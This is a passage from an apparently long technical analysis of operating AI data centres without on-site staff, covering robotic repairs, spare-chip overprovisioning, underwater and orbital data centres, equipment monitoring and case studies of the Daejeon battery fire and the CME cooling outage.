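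Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, predicts that in 15 years successful robots will have wheels and several arms, and that people will still call them humanoid. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects investors to lose a lot of money on today's designs. Investors evidently disagree, since they valued the humanoid maker Figure at $39 billion in September 2025. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, already performs factory tasks autonomously. To judge what that means for a site without people, we would need to know how many hours the robots worked and how often somebody had to step in.

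Meta's machines in Ohio, with wheels, a lift and one arm, are already close to what Brooks describes. Such designs look like the better choice for common jobs, but rare jobs are more difficult. Suppose a site has 20,000 physical jobs a year and specialised robots can do 95% of them. The site would still need a person for the other 1,000, or about three times a day, and nobody would build a separate machine for a job that comes up twice a year. A general-purpose robot would be useful for these jobs, even if it were slow and needed several attempts.

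Specialised robots also need new skills whenever the hardware changes. Large cloud companies use dozens of transceiver designs. Some multi-fibre plugs have flat end faces and others have faces angled at eight degrees, and Microsoft's robots have to recognise and handle both. Training on computer-generated images can prepare a robot for a new part before it arrives, but at Microsoft, engineers designed the images, trained the software and examined the failures. A site without people would need an AI to do that work and to test the retrained robot on spare equipment before it worked on a live rack.

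### What a 95% success rate leaves for people

At the assumed failure rate of 1%, the site needs 2,000 transceiver replacements a year. With a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, this gives:

2,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 100 failed attempts a year

The robot would therefore leave about two jobs a week for people. At the 83.3% success rate that Microsoft measured for simple reseating, it would leave 333 a year, or nearly one a day. If a replacement has seven steps and an error in any of them makes it fail, a 95% overall success rate requires each step to succeed 99.3% of the time.

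Two a week is optimistic because it leaves out the reseating and cleaning that come before a replacement. If reseating fixes half of all faulty links and cleaning fixes half of the rest, the 2,000 replacements would follow 8,000 reseatings and 4,000 cleanings, making 14,000 jobs a year. At a 5% failure rate, 700 of them would fail, or 13 a week. The 8,000 faults come to 22 a day, within the range of two to 55 a day that published failure rates for links imply.

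Microsoft's failures were concentrated at the ends of the switch, so a second attempt would help less than if failures were random. With random failures, only five of the 2,000 replacements a year would fail twice. Suppose instead that the robot always succeeds at 90% of the ports and half the time at the other 10%. Its overall success rate is still 95%, but 50 replacements a year would fail twice. Trying again from another angle, or with a different gripper, would probably achieve more than repeating the same movement.

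Some failed repairs do little harm. If the robot stops with the old transceiver still in place, the link is no worse than before, and an operator might leave it, since 100 dead transceivers are 0.05% of the site's total. Briefly knocking out a neighbouring link is worse, because Hong and colleagues warn that one failed link can take a significant part of an AI cluster offline. Even so, if 1% of the 14,000 jobs interrupted a training run, that would add 140 interruptions to the roughly 8,900 that the site's software already has to handle each year.

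A crushed server or a broken coolant hose would be harder to tolerate. If a robot destroyed an eight-chip server once in every 10,000 jobs, the site would lose one or two servers a year, each with $200,000 to $320,000 worth of chips. Leaking coolant could reach the racks below. A robot's force limits therefore matter more than its success rate, and a protection system should enforce those limits.

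Repair robots would not need to be fast. If each of the 14,000 jobs took half an hour, the work would fill 7,000 hours, or 80% of a year for one robot working around the clock. Allowing for travel and charging, two or three robots could manage. Microsoft's idea of keeping each robot in one row would avoid the travel but require more robots. With 20 racks in a row, the site would need 50 robots, each doing less than one job a day and needing maintenance of its own.

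Hong and colleagues also suggest that robots could prevent faults. If reseating has fixed several links on a switch, a robot could reseat the switch's other transceivers during a quiet period, which costs too much to do with technicians. Robots would need to be far more reliable to do this. At a 95% success rate, a robot that reseated all 96 transceivers on a full switch would fail about five times, and some of those failures could break links that had been working. At 99.9%, it would fail about once in ten switches.

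Showing such reliability takes many trials, but a large site would produce them quickly. About 60 successes in a row would give 95% confidence that a robot succeeds more than 95% of the time. The same confidence in a success rate above 99.9% would take about 3,000 in a row, which the illustrative site could complete in 11 weeks. Meta's robots have worked at Altoona for more than a year, so Meta may already have enough data to settle much of this question.

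### Designing racks for robots

A former Meta employee told WIRED that data-centre hardware had always been designed for human hands, to make every repair a five-minute job. Redesigning it for robots would remove some of the difficulty of automating repairs.

Transceivers are an obvious place to start. Their electrical contacts and latches already follow standards, but the part that people hold varies in shape, colour, material and stiffness. Hong and colleagues recommend reducing this variety. A single type of rigid tab with a printed marker would make transceivers much easier for a robot to find and grip. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (2025) describes a similar approach to vehicle wiring, in which engineers changed the connector's shape to suit the gripper.

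Cable layout also matters. Microsoft's robot failed mostly at the ends of the switch, so an operator could leave those ports empty. On a switch with two rows of 18 ports, that would mean losing the two end ports in each row, or 4 of the 36 (11%). Routing the cables so that they don't bunch up at the ends would be cheaper.

Present robots cannot handle tightly packed cables. Hong and colleagues hope that fully automated halls could fit equipment more densely, since nobody would need room to work, but at first any space saved would have to come from narrowing the aisles rather than from packing cables closer together at the front of the switch.

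Some designs avoid the need to handle loose cables. Several companies sell robotic patch panels, closed cabinets in which a small mechanism moves fibres between ports. If a link fails, the panel can connect a spare. The mechanism always works in a layout built for it. Another option is to build the optics into the switch. If links then lasted five times longer, as Meta found, the site would have about 400 optical failures a year instead of 2,000. Each repair might be a bigger job, because the failed part would no longer be a plug-in module.

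Servers could change in the same way. Today a technician may have to disconnect network cables, power and coolant hoses before pulling one out. If all of these used blind-mate connectors at the back, which join automatically when the server slides into place, a robot would only need to pull out one server and push in another. The robot would still need a lift and enough strength to handle the weight, and a person or another machine would have to repair the removed servers elsewhere.

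Replacing whole racks would make the robot's job simpler still. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft told WIRED that the company is looking at using robots to replace failed racks. The illustrative site, though, has only a thousand racks, each containing about 50 chips. If it replaced a rack each time a server's hardware broke, it would make 1,500 to 3,700 replacements a year. It would make more sense to wait until several servers in the same rack had failed.

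Even if every new server model suited robots from tomorrow, a typical site would take more than three years to replace its old servers. A new site could have robot-friendly racks from the start, which makes it a much better candidate for running without people than any data centre now in use. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* describes a broader goal of using robots throughout the life of the hardware, from assembling the racks to taking them apart.

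## Leaving broken hardware in place

An operator can also choose not to repair its computers. It installs more chips than it needs, software switches off whatever fails, and a crew replaces everything after a few years. Whether this makes sense depends mainly on how often the hardware fails, and measured rates range from well under 1% to about 60% a year.

### How many chips to install

Suppose every working chip is equally likely to fail in any given year, whatever its age. If λ is the yearly failure rate and N chips are working, the site loses chips at a rate of λN a year. After t years, the number still working is

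N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start. To have 50,000 chips left after t years, the site must start with 50,000 × e^(λt).

| Yearly failure rate | Left of 50,000 after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Needed to have 50,000 after 3 years | Needed to have 50,000 after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 49,600 | 49,300 | 50,500 | 50,800 |
| 3% | 45,700 | 43,000 | 54,700 | 58,100 |
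| 10% | 37,000 | 30,300 | 67,500 | 82,400 |
| 24% | 24,300 | 15,100 | 102,700 | 166,000 |
| 60% | 8,300 | 2,500 | 302,500 | 1,004,300 |

The two lowest rates are close to what Microsoft measured for ordinary servers, on the seabed and on land. The two highest correspond to the 2% and 5% a month that IBM reported for its AI hardware, according to *ReviveMoE*. At 3% a year, installing 16% more chips than needed is enough for five years. At 60% a year, the site would need to start with a million chips to have 50,000 still working after five years.

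Only failures that need a physical repair or a hardware reset should count towards λ. For example, *Leto* (2026) points out that some memory errors crash a program but leave the GPU able to run another in its place.

Spare chips are more useful if they stay switched off until they are needed. At a 10% failure rate, running all 82,400 chips from the first day would take about 206 MW including cooling, which would require nine generators instead of five. If the site ran only 50,000 chips at a time and started a spare whenever one failed, it would use 25,000 spares in five years. It would need 75,000 chips in total and no extra generators, provided that idle chips don't fail and always start when needed.

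Those 25,000 spares would cost between $625 million and $1 billion. A site that replaced every failed chip would use as many, but it could buy them later, when better ones were available. It could also fix some servers with a cheaper part.

An owner who wants the most computing for the money, and doesn't need a fixed minimum, could install no spares and let capacity fall. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calls the resulting increase in cost the lifetime penalty. Over T years it is

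λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

At an annual failure rate of 10%, each unit of computing over five years costs 27% more in hardware than if nothing had failed. At 20%, it costs 58% more.

### Healthy chips behind a broken part

A working chip is useless if the switch that connects it or the pump that cools it has failed. Suppose each rack of 50 chips depends on one switch and one pump, and the chips themselves fail at 3% a year. Alibaba's figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* imply that about 0.6% of rack switches crash or have a critical error each year. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) assumes a pump failure rate of 4%.

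If nobody repairs or restarts anything, these rates add up to 7.6% for every chip. After five years, 43,000 chips would still work, but 8,800 of them would be stranded, leaving 34,200 usable. Sharing one pump among 20 racks would leave the average loss from pumps unchanged, but each pump failure would strand up to 1,000 chips at once.

Duplicating the shared parts prevents most of this. A single pump has an 18% chance of failing within five years, but two independent pumps have a 3% chance of both failing. With two pumps and two switches per rack, the site would keep about 41,600 usable chips. Alibaba already connects each server to two separate rack switches for this reason.

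A broken part must also be safe to leave. A dead chip does no harm, but a leaking hose can damage the equipment around it, so the site needs valves that can shut off a small section of the cooling loop. Turyshev calculates that a 5 kW computing module that loses its coolant warms by about 0.4°C a second, using up a 25°C margin in about a minute. Local electronics must cut the module's power within seconds, before software has time to move its work elsewhere.

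Generators fail far too often for this approach. Without repairs, the site would go through about 110 of them in five years.

### Microsoft's Project Natick

Microsoft tested the approach with Project Natick, its data centre on the seabed off Scotland. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that the company left 855 servers there for 25 months and eight days, and ran another 135 in an ordinary data centre for comparison. Six of the 855 failed, against eight of the 135. (CRN's *Microsoft's Underwater Data Center A Success* counts 864 servers on the seabed, which makes no practical difference.)

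That works out to about 0.3% a year underwater and 2.8% on land, hence Microsoft's claim of one-eighth the failure rate. The seabed servers were almost certainly more reliable, but with only 14 failures in total, the land servers' true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 times the underwater rate.

Microsoft's researchers suggested two main reasons. They had filled the vessel with nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was inside to bump the components. DCD also mentions the steady temperature of the sea. The experiment changed all three at once, so the comparison can't show how much each helped.

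On land, an operator could fill a hall with nitrogen if people never went in, and suitable robots could still work there. But robots can bump components too. If the lack of disturbance was the main benefit, a hall that left its broken servers in place would keep more of that benefit than one where robots made repairs.

Microsoft had expected to lose some servers. Ben Cutler, the project's manager, said in Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft* that he had modelled how many the company could lose and still match the economics of a data centre on land. He said the results were considerably better than the model required.

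Even so, Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, told DCD, "My team worked on it, and it worked", but said she was not building subsea data centres anywhere. The company gave few details about why, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers*. The failure rate was evidently not the problem. A commentator in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* pointed to the difficulty of servicing, since people already complain about working on servers in tanks of liquid on land. Walsh said Microsoft was interested in robots mainly because some new servers are very heavy, and that it still needed people.

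### China's underwater data centres

China has gone further by running underwater data centres commercially. The first opened off Hainan in 2023, according to ETV Bharat's *World's First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacentre Starts Operations In China* (2026). A second, about 10 km off Shanghai's Lingang area, began full commercial operation in May 2026. Canakci (2026), in *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*, reports that it has a capacity of 24 MW and is powered by offshore wind turbines.

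It isn't clear how much of the Lingang underwater data centre's 24 MW capacity is in use. *China's "World's First" Underwater Data Centre Begins Operations* describes a first phase of 2.3 MW, a second that brings the total to 24 MW, and nearly 2,000 servers, some with GPUs. If those servers used all 24 MW, they would average 12 kW each, which is plausible only if most are large AI servers. At 2.3 MW they would average just over 1 kW, which is more typical of ordinary servers. Republic World's *China Switches On World's First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre for AI Workloads* calls Lingang a demonstration project with a "planned" capacity of 24 MW.

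Replacing parts underwater is much harder than in an ordinary rack, so the operators rely on sealed modules and remote monitoring, according to Antena 3's *China a activat primul centru de date subacvatic din lume*. The operators apparently haven't published a failure rate. One for the GPU servers would be especially useful, because Natick had no GPU servers.

### Data centres in orbit

Orbital data centres, which are still at an early stage, would be even harder to reach. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a test satellite carrying four of its AI chips, which can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool down, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 US regulators gave SpaceX permission to deploy up to a million computing satellites.

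Companies plan to treat data centre satellites as disposable, according to Universe Today's *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues in his August 2026 study that large orbital data centres must be repairable. In his example, robots do the routine work on a 1 MW cluster of ten 100 kW satellites and one spare, with 200 computing modules of 5 kW each.

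| Reason for the work | Robot operations per MW per year | Tonnes launched per MW per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planned replacement of ageing hardware | 323–349 | 2.9–4.0 |
| Failures and worn-out parts | about 70 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Loss of whole satellites | not counted | 0.5–1.5 |
| Propellant, other supplies and packaging | not counted | 0.6–1.5 |
| Total | 393–419 | 5.3–9.0 |

Most of the operations therefore come from assumptions about how soon the owner will want new equipment, not from breakdowns. Computing modules are assumed to be replaced every four years and storage every five. With 700 storage modules in the design, storage alone accounts for 140 operations a year. An owner willing to keep old drives, or to leave dead ones in place, could avoid much of that work.

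Turyshev makes clear that the failure rates are also assumptions. He gives each computing module a 12% chance of failing per year. IBM's rates, applied to 16 kW servers and scaled down to 5 kW, give about 8% to 19%, so his figure is reasonable for hardware on the ground, but perhaps optimistic for hardware that must also survive launch and radiation. He thinks the true rate could differ from his by a factor of two to four. Even at four times his rate, failures would cause about 140 operations a year, far fewer than planned replacement would.

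Turyshev's main argument for repair is that it reduces launch weight. Replacing all ten 5-tonne satellites every four years would take 12.5 tonnes of launches a year, while replacing only the computing modules would take 1.25 tonnes. This tenfold difference exaggerates the benefit, because a repairable cluster also needs new pumps, batteries and other parts. By his figures, planned replacement and failures together take 4.2 to 6 tonnes a year. Disposable satellites would need about 13 tonnes a year, including enough spare modules to last four years. Repair would therefore cut the launch weight by a factor of two or three, before counting the 5 to 10 tonnes of robots, fittings and spare parts that each megawatt would need at the start.

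The four-year replacement cycle matters even more. Disposable satellites kept for eight years would need only about 7 tonnes of launches a year, not much more than the repairable cluster, though the repairable cluster would still get new chips twice as often. The case for repair in orbit therefore depends more on chips becoming outdated than on chips breaking.

Turyshev's design also uses spare capacity, because help from Earth would take about 180 days to arrive. In his example, one satellite fails every five years on average, and each failure removes 10% of the cluster's computing capacity. Waiting for replacements would reduce average capacity by about 1%. With a spare satellite that starts within a day, the loss falls to about 0.005%.

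Nobody has shown that robots can do the work. Space robots controlled from the ground have replaced batteries and cameras on the International Space Station, but they have not replaced hundreds of parts a year on their own. At 100 MW, Turyshev's figures imply about 40,000 operations a year. If robots failed at 1% of them, 400 a year would remain.

### Whether the results apply to AI hardware

Microsoft's Natick servers had no GPUs. At the failure rates IBM reports, AI servers fail about 9 to 21 times as often as Natick's servers did on land, though IBM may define a failure differently. That difference is at least as large as the reduction in failures Microsoft found from putting servers on the seabed.

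The conditions inside Natick also would not necessarily help with the common faults in AI hardware. GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' 32,000-GPU job, while devices on the servers' internal connections and the network together caused 23% of them. Nitrogen and the absence of people could plausibly protect connectors and cables, but they seem less likely to prevent faults in memory sealed inside the chip package.

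If AI hardware fails at 24% a year and Natick's eightfold improvement applied to every kind of fault, the rate would fall to 3%, and the site would need 58,100 chips to have 50,000 left after five years. If the improvement applied only to faults in the internal connections and the network, the rate would fall to about 19%, and the site would need about 130,000 chips. The choice between repair and spare chips could therefore depend on which faults the improvement applies to, although these interruptions are only a rough guide to which parts need replacing.

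Newer chips may make the problem worse. In *Leto*'s comparison, H100s had 3.2 times as many memory errors as A100s and 2.4 times as much memory. *Leto* suggests that the extra memory may cause the extra errors, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

Liquid cooling could lower or raise failure rates. It can keep temperatures steadier and reduces the need for fans, but it adds pumps, hoses and joints that can leak. There appear to be no published failure rates for liquid-cooled AI racks left without repair. Microsoft told DCD that it would keep using Natick as a research platform, including for tests of servers immersed in liquid.

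A fairly simple direct test would be to seal 100 AI servers in nitrogen and run another 100 in an ordinary hall, using about 3% of the illustrative site's servers in total. At a failure rate of 24% a year, about 21 of the ordinary servers would fail in the first year. If Natick's full benefit carried over, only about three of the sealed servers would fail. If sealing helped only with connections, about 17 would fail, and the operator would need many more servers to distinguish the difference from chance.

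## Maintaining cooling and electrical equipment

Cooling and electrical equipment needs regular upkeep because a leaking pump gets worse and a loose electrical joint can start a fire, whereas a site can leave a dead chip in its rack for years. Much of this upkeep is heavier work than any done in the racks.

The table sorts the main recurring jobs by what can do them today. The intervals are typical, but manufacturers' instructions for particular machines can differ widely. "Fixed machines" are devices built into the equipment for one purpose, such as a small pump that adds chemicals to the water.

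| Equipment | Sensors, continuously | Fixed machines | Mobile robots | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | vibration, temperature | switch to a standby pump, monthly | look for drips, daily | replace seals and bearings, every 3 to 5 years |
| Chillers | pressure, temperature | brush the water tubes, daily | listen for leaks, weekly | overhaul the compressor, every 5 to 10 years |
| Coolant and tower water | acidity, dissolved salts | add chemicals, continuously | look for scale and slime, weekly | refill chemical tanks, monthly; take laboratory samples, every 3 months |
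| Filters | pressure drop | flush with water, daily | look for leaks, weekly | replace, every 3 to 12 months |
| UPS batteries | voltage, temperature | test discharge, yearly | look for swelling, monthly | replace, after 4 to 6 years (lead-acid) or 10 to 15 (lithium-ion) |
| Breakers | temperature of joints | open and close as a test, yearly | take thermal images, monthly | clean, lubricate and test, every 1 to 5 years |
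| Transformers | gases in the oil | adjust the voltage, as needed | look for oil leaks, weekly | replace seals and insulators, every 10 to 20 years |

People still do nearly every job that involves opening a machine or carrying parts. Suppose the illustrative site has 60 large pumps that need new seals or bearings every four years, 400 breakers that need servicing every three years, and 2,000 battery modules that last 12 years. That comes to about 315 jobs a year, or six a week, not counting chillers, filters or unexpected failures.

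### What the readings reveal

Many operators service their machines on fixed dates. Condition monitoring instead means measuring a machine's state and repairing it when the readings change. This suits a site without people because it reduces unnecessary repairs, each of which risks damaging the machine.

Vibration is the most useful reading for pumps, fans and motors. A pump that turns 1,500 times a minute shakes 25 times a second if its rotor is out of balance. If the pump and motor shafts are out of line, it often shakes at twice that rate. A pit in the outer ring of a ball bearing causes a small knock whenever a ball rolls over it, at a frequency of

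f = (n ÷ 2) × r × (1 − d ÷ D)

where n is the number of balls, r is the revolutions per second, d is the diameter of a ball and D is the diameter of the circle that the balls' centres follow. With eight balls, and d a fifth of D, the knocks come 80 times a second. Software that detects a growing vibration at that frequency can identify the damaged ring, often weeks before the bearing fails.

A thermal camera can find bad electrical joints because they run hotter than similar joints nearby. The heat a joint gives off equals the current squared times its resistance, so 1,000 amps through 10 millionths of an ohm produces 10 watts. If the joint loosens and its resistance rises tenfold, it produces 100 watts. At half the current it gives off only a quarter of the heat, so an inspection under light load can miss it. Thermal cameras also can't see through metal doors, so the switchgear would need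 internal sensors or windows that let infrared through.

Metal particles in a chiller's oil come from wear in its compressor. In an oil-filled transformer, the gases dissolved in the oil indicate the type of fault. Acetylene suggests arcing, ethylene suggests severe overheating, and hydrogen on its own often suggests partial discharge (tiny sparks that cross only part of the insulation). These sparks also give off radio pulses and ultrasound, which sensors on a cabinet can detect. The sparks may continue for months before the insulation fails, but sometimes they give little warning.

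Batteries can give even less warning. A lithium-ion battery caught fire in 2022 at a data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul, and The Asia Business Daily reported that its monitoring system showed nothing abnormal until just before the fire. A battery that burned at the South Korean government's data centre in September 2025 was past its recommended ten-year life but had reportedly passed an inspection, according to the same newspaper's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*. An unattended site should therefore replace its batteries by age rather than wait for a bad reading.

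### False alarms and missed faults

A more sensitive alarm catches more faults but also goes off more often on healthy machines. Suppose software checks 500 machines every week. Each check detects a developing fault 95% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of healthy machines. If 20 faults develop in a year, the software catches 19 at the first check. But its 26,000 checks a year produce about 520 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 28 is real.

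Waiting for two bad readings in a row would cut the false alarms to about ten a year if wrong readings were independent, but a loose sensor would probably give a wrong reading both times. The software would still catch 18 of the 20 faults, a week later than before.

How sensitive the alarm should be depends on what happens next. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when

chance of a real fault > cost of acting needlessly ÷ cost of missing the fault

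If a bearing failure costs $50,000 and sending a robot to inspect the pump costs $500, the inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. An alarm that is right one time in 28, or about 3.6% of the time, is therefore enough to send the robot. If taking the pump apart costs $10,000, the chance of a fault should be above 20% before doing so. A site with inspection robots can therefore use very sensitive alarms, as long as most of them lead to an inspection rather than a repair.

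### Robots that inspect

The best-known inspection robot is Spot, a four-legged machine about the size of a medium dog. Its maker, Boston Dynamics, has deployed more than 1,000 of them in over 35 countries, according to Automated Warehouse's *Boston Dynamics’ Spot expands sensing, software features*. Spot takes thermal images of pumps, motors and electrical equipment. Users can set an alert for when a machine gets too hot or its temperature differs too much from that of its neighbours, according to Power Transmission Engineering. A sound camera can locate unusual noises, and a Google AI model added in 2026 reads gauges, as Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* (2026) reports.

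Novva Data Centers uses several Spots at its 1.5-million-square-foot site in Utah. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, Jacobs describes them collecting environmental data and alerting technicians to overheating power units or cooling faults. Staff then decide what to do. ANYbotics, a Swiss company, sells similar robots for industrial plants, including a version for places where gas could explode. That version would be useful around the illustrative site's generators.

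Boston Dynamics' Spot robot costs between $175,000 and $300,000, and the company claims that most customers recover the cost within 18 months. That would require savings of $117,000 to $200,000 a year, roughly what Jacobs says a single human guard can cost. If a fixed sensor costs $500, the cheapest Spot costs as much as 350 of them, and they measure continuously and never need charging. A new site would do better to install sensors for everything its designers can anticipate and use robots for what they can't, such as a puddle in an unexpected place. Using robots to read gauges is mainly useful at old plants, since modern gauges can send their readings over the network.

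These robots find faults but don't fix them. Spot can open doors with its arm, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamic's "Spot" can now open doors on its own*, but lifting a motor off its mount is much harder. There appear to be no published cases of a mobile robot replacing a large pump or breaker in a working data centre.

### Replacing a leaking pump

Suppose a large cooling pump starts to drip where its shaft enters the casing because the seal there, a pair of very flat rings pressed together, has worn out. Software starts a standby pump, checks the flow and stops the leaking pump. It can also open the motor's breaker, but a technician still has to lock the breaker open and test the cable.

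The technician then closes the valves on either side of the pump. Valves that have stood open for years don't always close fully, so the technician opens a drain and watches the pressure. If it doesn't fall to zero, the team has to isolate a larger part of the loop and may lose more cooling. If it does, the technician drains the coolant into a container, disconnects the pump from the motor and lifts out the rotating part with a hoist. The new seal must be perfectly clean, because a speck of grit can make it leak immediately.

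Reassembling the pump is just as delicate. The technician lines up the two shafts to within about a twentieth of a millimetre, usually with a laser, because a misaligned pump soon wears out its new seal. The team refills the pump, lets out trapped air, checks that the motor turns the right way, and watches for drips and vibration during a test run.

Better design could avoid much of this work. With motorised valves, quick couplings, and the pump and motor on a single frame, a robot could replace the whole unit and leave the seal repair for later. Some pumps drive their rotor with magnets through a closed wall, so they have no shaft seal to leak.

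Replacing a high-voltage breaker is more dangerous but may be easier to automate. Many large breakers sit on a carriage that slides in and out of a cabinet. A mistake can cause an arc flash, an explosion of hot gas and molten metal, so operators often use a motor to withdraw the breaker while standing at a safe distance. Somebody still has to test and earth the circuit, wheel out a breaker that can weigh more than 200 kg, and fit another with the same rating and settings. Robots would remove the risk to people, but a short circuit would still wreck the switchgear.

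### The battery fire in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon caught fire during work to move lithium-ion batteries from the server rooms to the basement, a safety measure its managers had chosen after the Pangyo fire. Talib (2025) reports in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* that some of these batteries stood 60 cm from running servers.

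State auditors later found that unregistered subcontractors had taken battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the auditors presumed that sparks between two racks started the fire. Police found that the workers had not properly discharged the batteries either. The workers had plenty of experience installing such systems but almost none moving them, according to a police official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *5 charged over data center fire with discovery of illegal subcontracting* (2025).

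A robot would be good at following an isolation procedure, and an interlock could keep it away from a rack until the power was off. But a disconnected battery still holds energy, so the procedure must also include discharging it. A robot would also need a written work plan, which the managers of one data centre had never required from their contractors.

The Asia Business Daily's *It seemed there was no preparation for the possibility of a fire* describes camera footage showing a larger explosion about a minute after the first sparks, which left very little time to react. The newspaper's *Financial Services Restored* reports that the automatic gas system went off but was ineffective. Talib explains that batteries of this type can burn without oxygen from the air, so firefighters also have to cool them. Filling a hall with nitrogen, as Microsoft did on the seabed, would therefore not stop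 such a fire.

South Korea's national AI strategy committee gives an official timeline of the fire in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). The fire began at about 20:15, but power to the burning room stayed on until 23:02, and the remaining computers did not finish shutting down until 06:20 the next morning. Staff had also asked firefighters not to use water because it could damage the equipment.

An unattended site could do better on both points. Its owner could decide in advance to sacrifice a burning room, and automatic controls could cut the power and turn on the water within seconds. But it would still need a fire brigade. More than 200 firefighters worked at Daejeon, and the fire flared up again about two hours after they brought it under control, according to The Asia Business Daily. The head of the fire service said his crews had trouble getting the building's plans (The Asia Business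 Daily, *Acting Fire Agency Chief*, 2025). At an empty site, software would have to open the gates and send the plans.

The fire gutted one server room, but all 709 government systems at the centre stopped, and restoring them took 95 days. Staff first had to get the cooling working on the lower floors. They then spent weeks cleaning dust from other rooms and equipment. Any robots that survived such a fire would have to do the same. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the data centre's own estimate.

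Keeping batteries well away from everything else would help an unattended site more than a better response plan. South Korea now requires fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers in public data centres. Talib also recommends considering lithium iron phosphate batteries, which take up more space but are less prone to such fires. Outside inspectors would still be valuable. Five months before the fire, an official turned away a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

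### The cooling failure at CME

In late 2025, a mistake in preparing for winter led to a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Workers there drain the cooling towers before freezing weather. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that, according to CyrusOne, staff and contractors did not follow the standard draining procedure, which overloaded the cooling system. A confidential report cited by Carrier Management (2025) describes the mistake as a change to the towers' operating mode that broke protocol.

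Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned its customers at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November. CME announced the halt more than 16 hours later, after the first repair attempts had made the problem worse and several chillers had failed. CyrusOne had to bring in more engineers and extra equipment to restore cooling.

Software could have prevented the original mistake fairly easily. Sensors and motorised valves can drain a tower when frost is coming, and return it to normal operation if the water gets too warm. Industry executives told Carrier Management that the site, which is about 20 years old, lacked basic automatic temperature controls. The case for automation is stronger here than in most outages, because the missing technology already exists.

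Recovering from a cooling failure would be harder without people. A chiller that has shut down to protect itself may need a technician to find the cause before it can safely restart. In August 2026, storms disturbed the grid supply to a data centre in Phoenix and affected several chillers. Botcrawl's *RadiusDC Phoenix Outage Caused by Major Cooling Failure* describes technicians restoring them one at a time, with one back by 7:45 a.m. and a third only after 3 p.m. Staff then checked equipment in person before switching it on.

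Switching equipment to another power supply is enough to recover from some failures. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) describes an outage in which a single failed UPS component stopped all three sets of chillers and water pumps. Staff restored cooling by connecting the affected equipment directly to the grid. Software could do this with motorised switches, but the illustrative site has no grid to connect to.

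Unlike an exchange, an AI data centre can respond to a loss of cooling by working more slowly. If the illustrative site lost half its cooling, it could halve its computing and continue to run.

CME could have moved its trading to a backup site near New York, but decided against it because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had. An unattended site with a backup elsewhere could use a fixed rule instead of a forecast. If moving costs as much as three hours of downtime, then moving after three hours costs at most twice as much as the best choice in hindsight, however long the outage lasts.

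### Platforms built for two visits a year

Oil companies have long run machinery in places that are expensive to visit. Maslin's *Less is more* reports that unmanned platforms are the norm in the southern North Sea. Norway's Oseberg H, a particularly simple example, began production in 2018. Operators control it from another platform, and maintenance crews visit once or twice a year.

The owner, Statoil (now Equinor), achieved this mostly by leaving out equipment and facilities. Offshore (2018) lists processing equipment, living quarters, drilling plant and a helideck among the omissions, and AOG Digital's *Unmanned Platform Starts Production at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* quotes a company executive as saying there was "not even a toilet". According to Offshore's *Unmanned Oseberg wellhead platform engineered for 25-year lifespan*, the builders also used corrosion-resistant metals to reduce maintenance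 and provided several landing points so that a ship could approach from different directions.

Visitors still do the physical work, which on such platforms typically includes testing shutdown valves, looking for corrosion and replacing faulty instruments. They arrive by gangway from a ship. The ship stays connected while anyone is on the platform, to provide beds and a means of escape, according to Havtil, the Norwegian safety regulator.

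Oseberg H gets few visits partly because other facilities process its oil. The illustrative site can't move its cooling equipment away from its chips, but it could use simpler equipment. Dry coolers, which blow air over sealed pipes, need no water treatment, and nobody has to drain them for the winter if the coolant contains antifreeze. However, they use more electricity on hot days.

The site could also save its planned maintenance for two visits a year, each covering about half of the 315 jobs. If a job takes two people one day, each visit would need 16 people for 20 working days.

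Between visits, spare equipment would have to cover failures. Suppose the 60 pumps work in five groups of 12, and each group needs ten working pumps. If every pump has a 2% chance of failing in six months, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one group has too few working pumps is less than 1%. If every pump has a 10% chance of failing, the chance rises to 44%. Pumps with the lower failure rate could therefore wait for repair until the next visit, but the generators could not, because they last only 42 days on average without repair.

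## Generating power on site without operators

Most of the site's pumps and breakers could go six months without a visit, but without repairs to its seven gas generating units, the site would run short of power after an average of only 42 days. To run longer, it would need either robots that can maintain the generators or a power source whose repairs are less urgent. The main alternatives to gas are solar panels with batteries and small nuclear reactors.

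| | Gas turbines | Solar panels and batteries | Small nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
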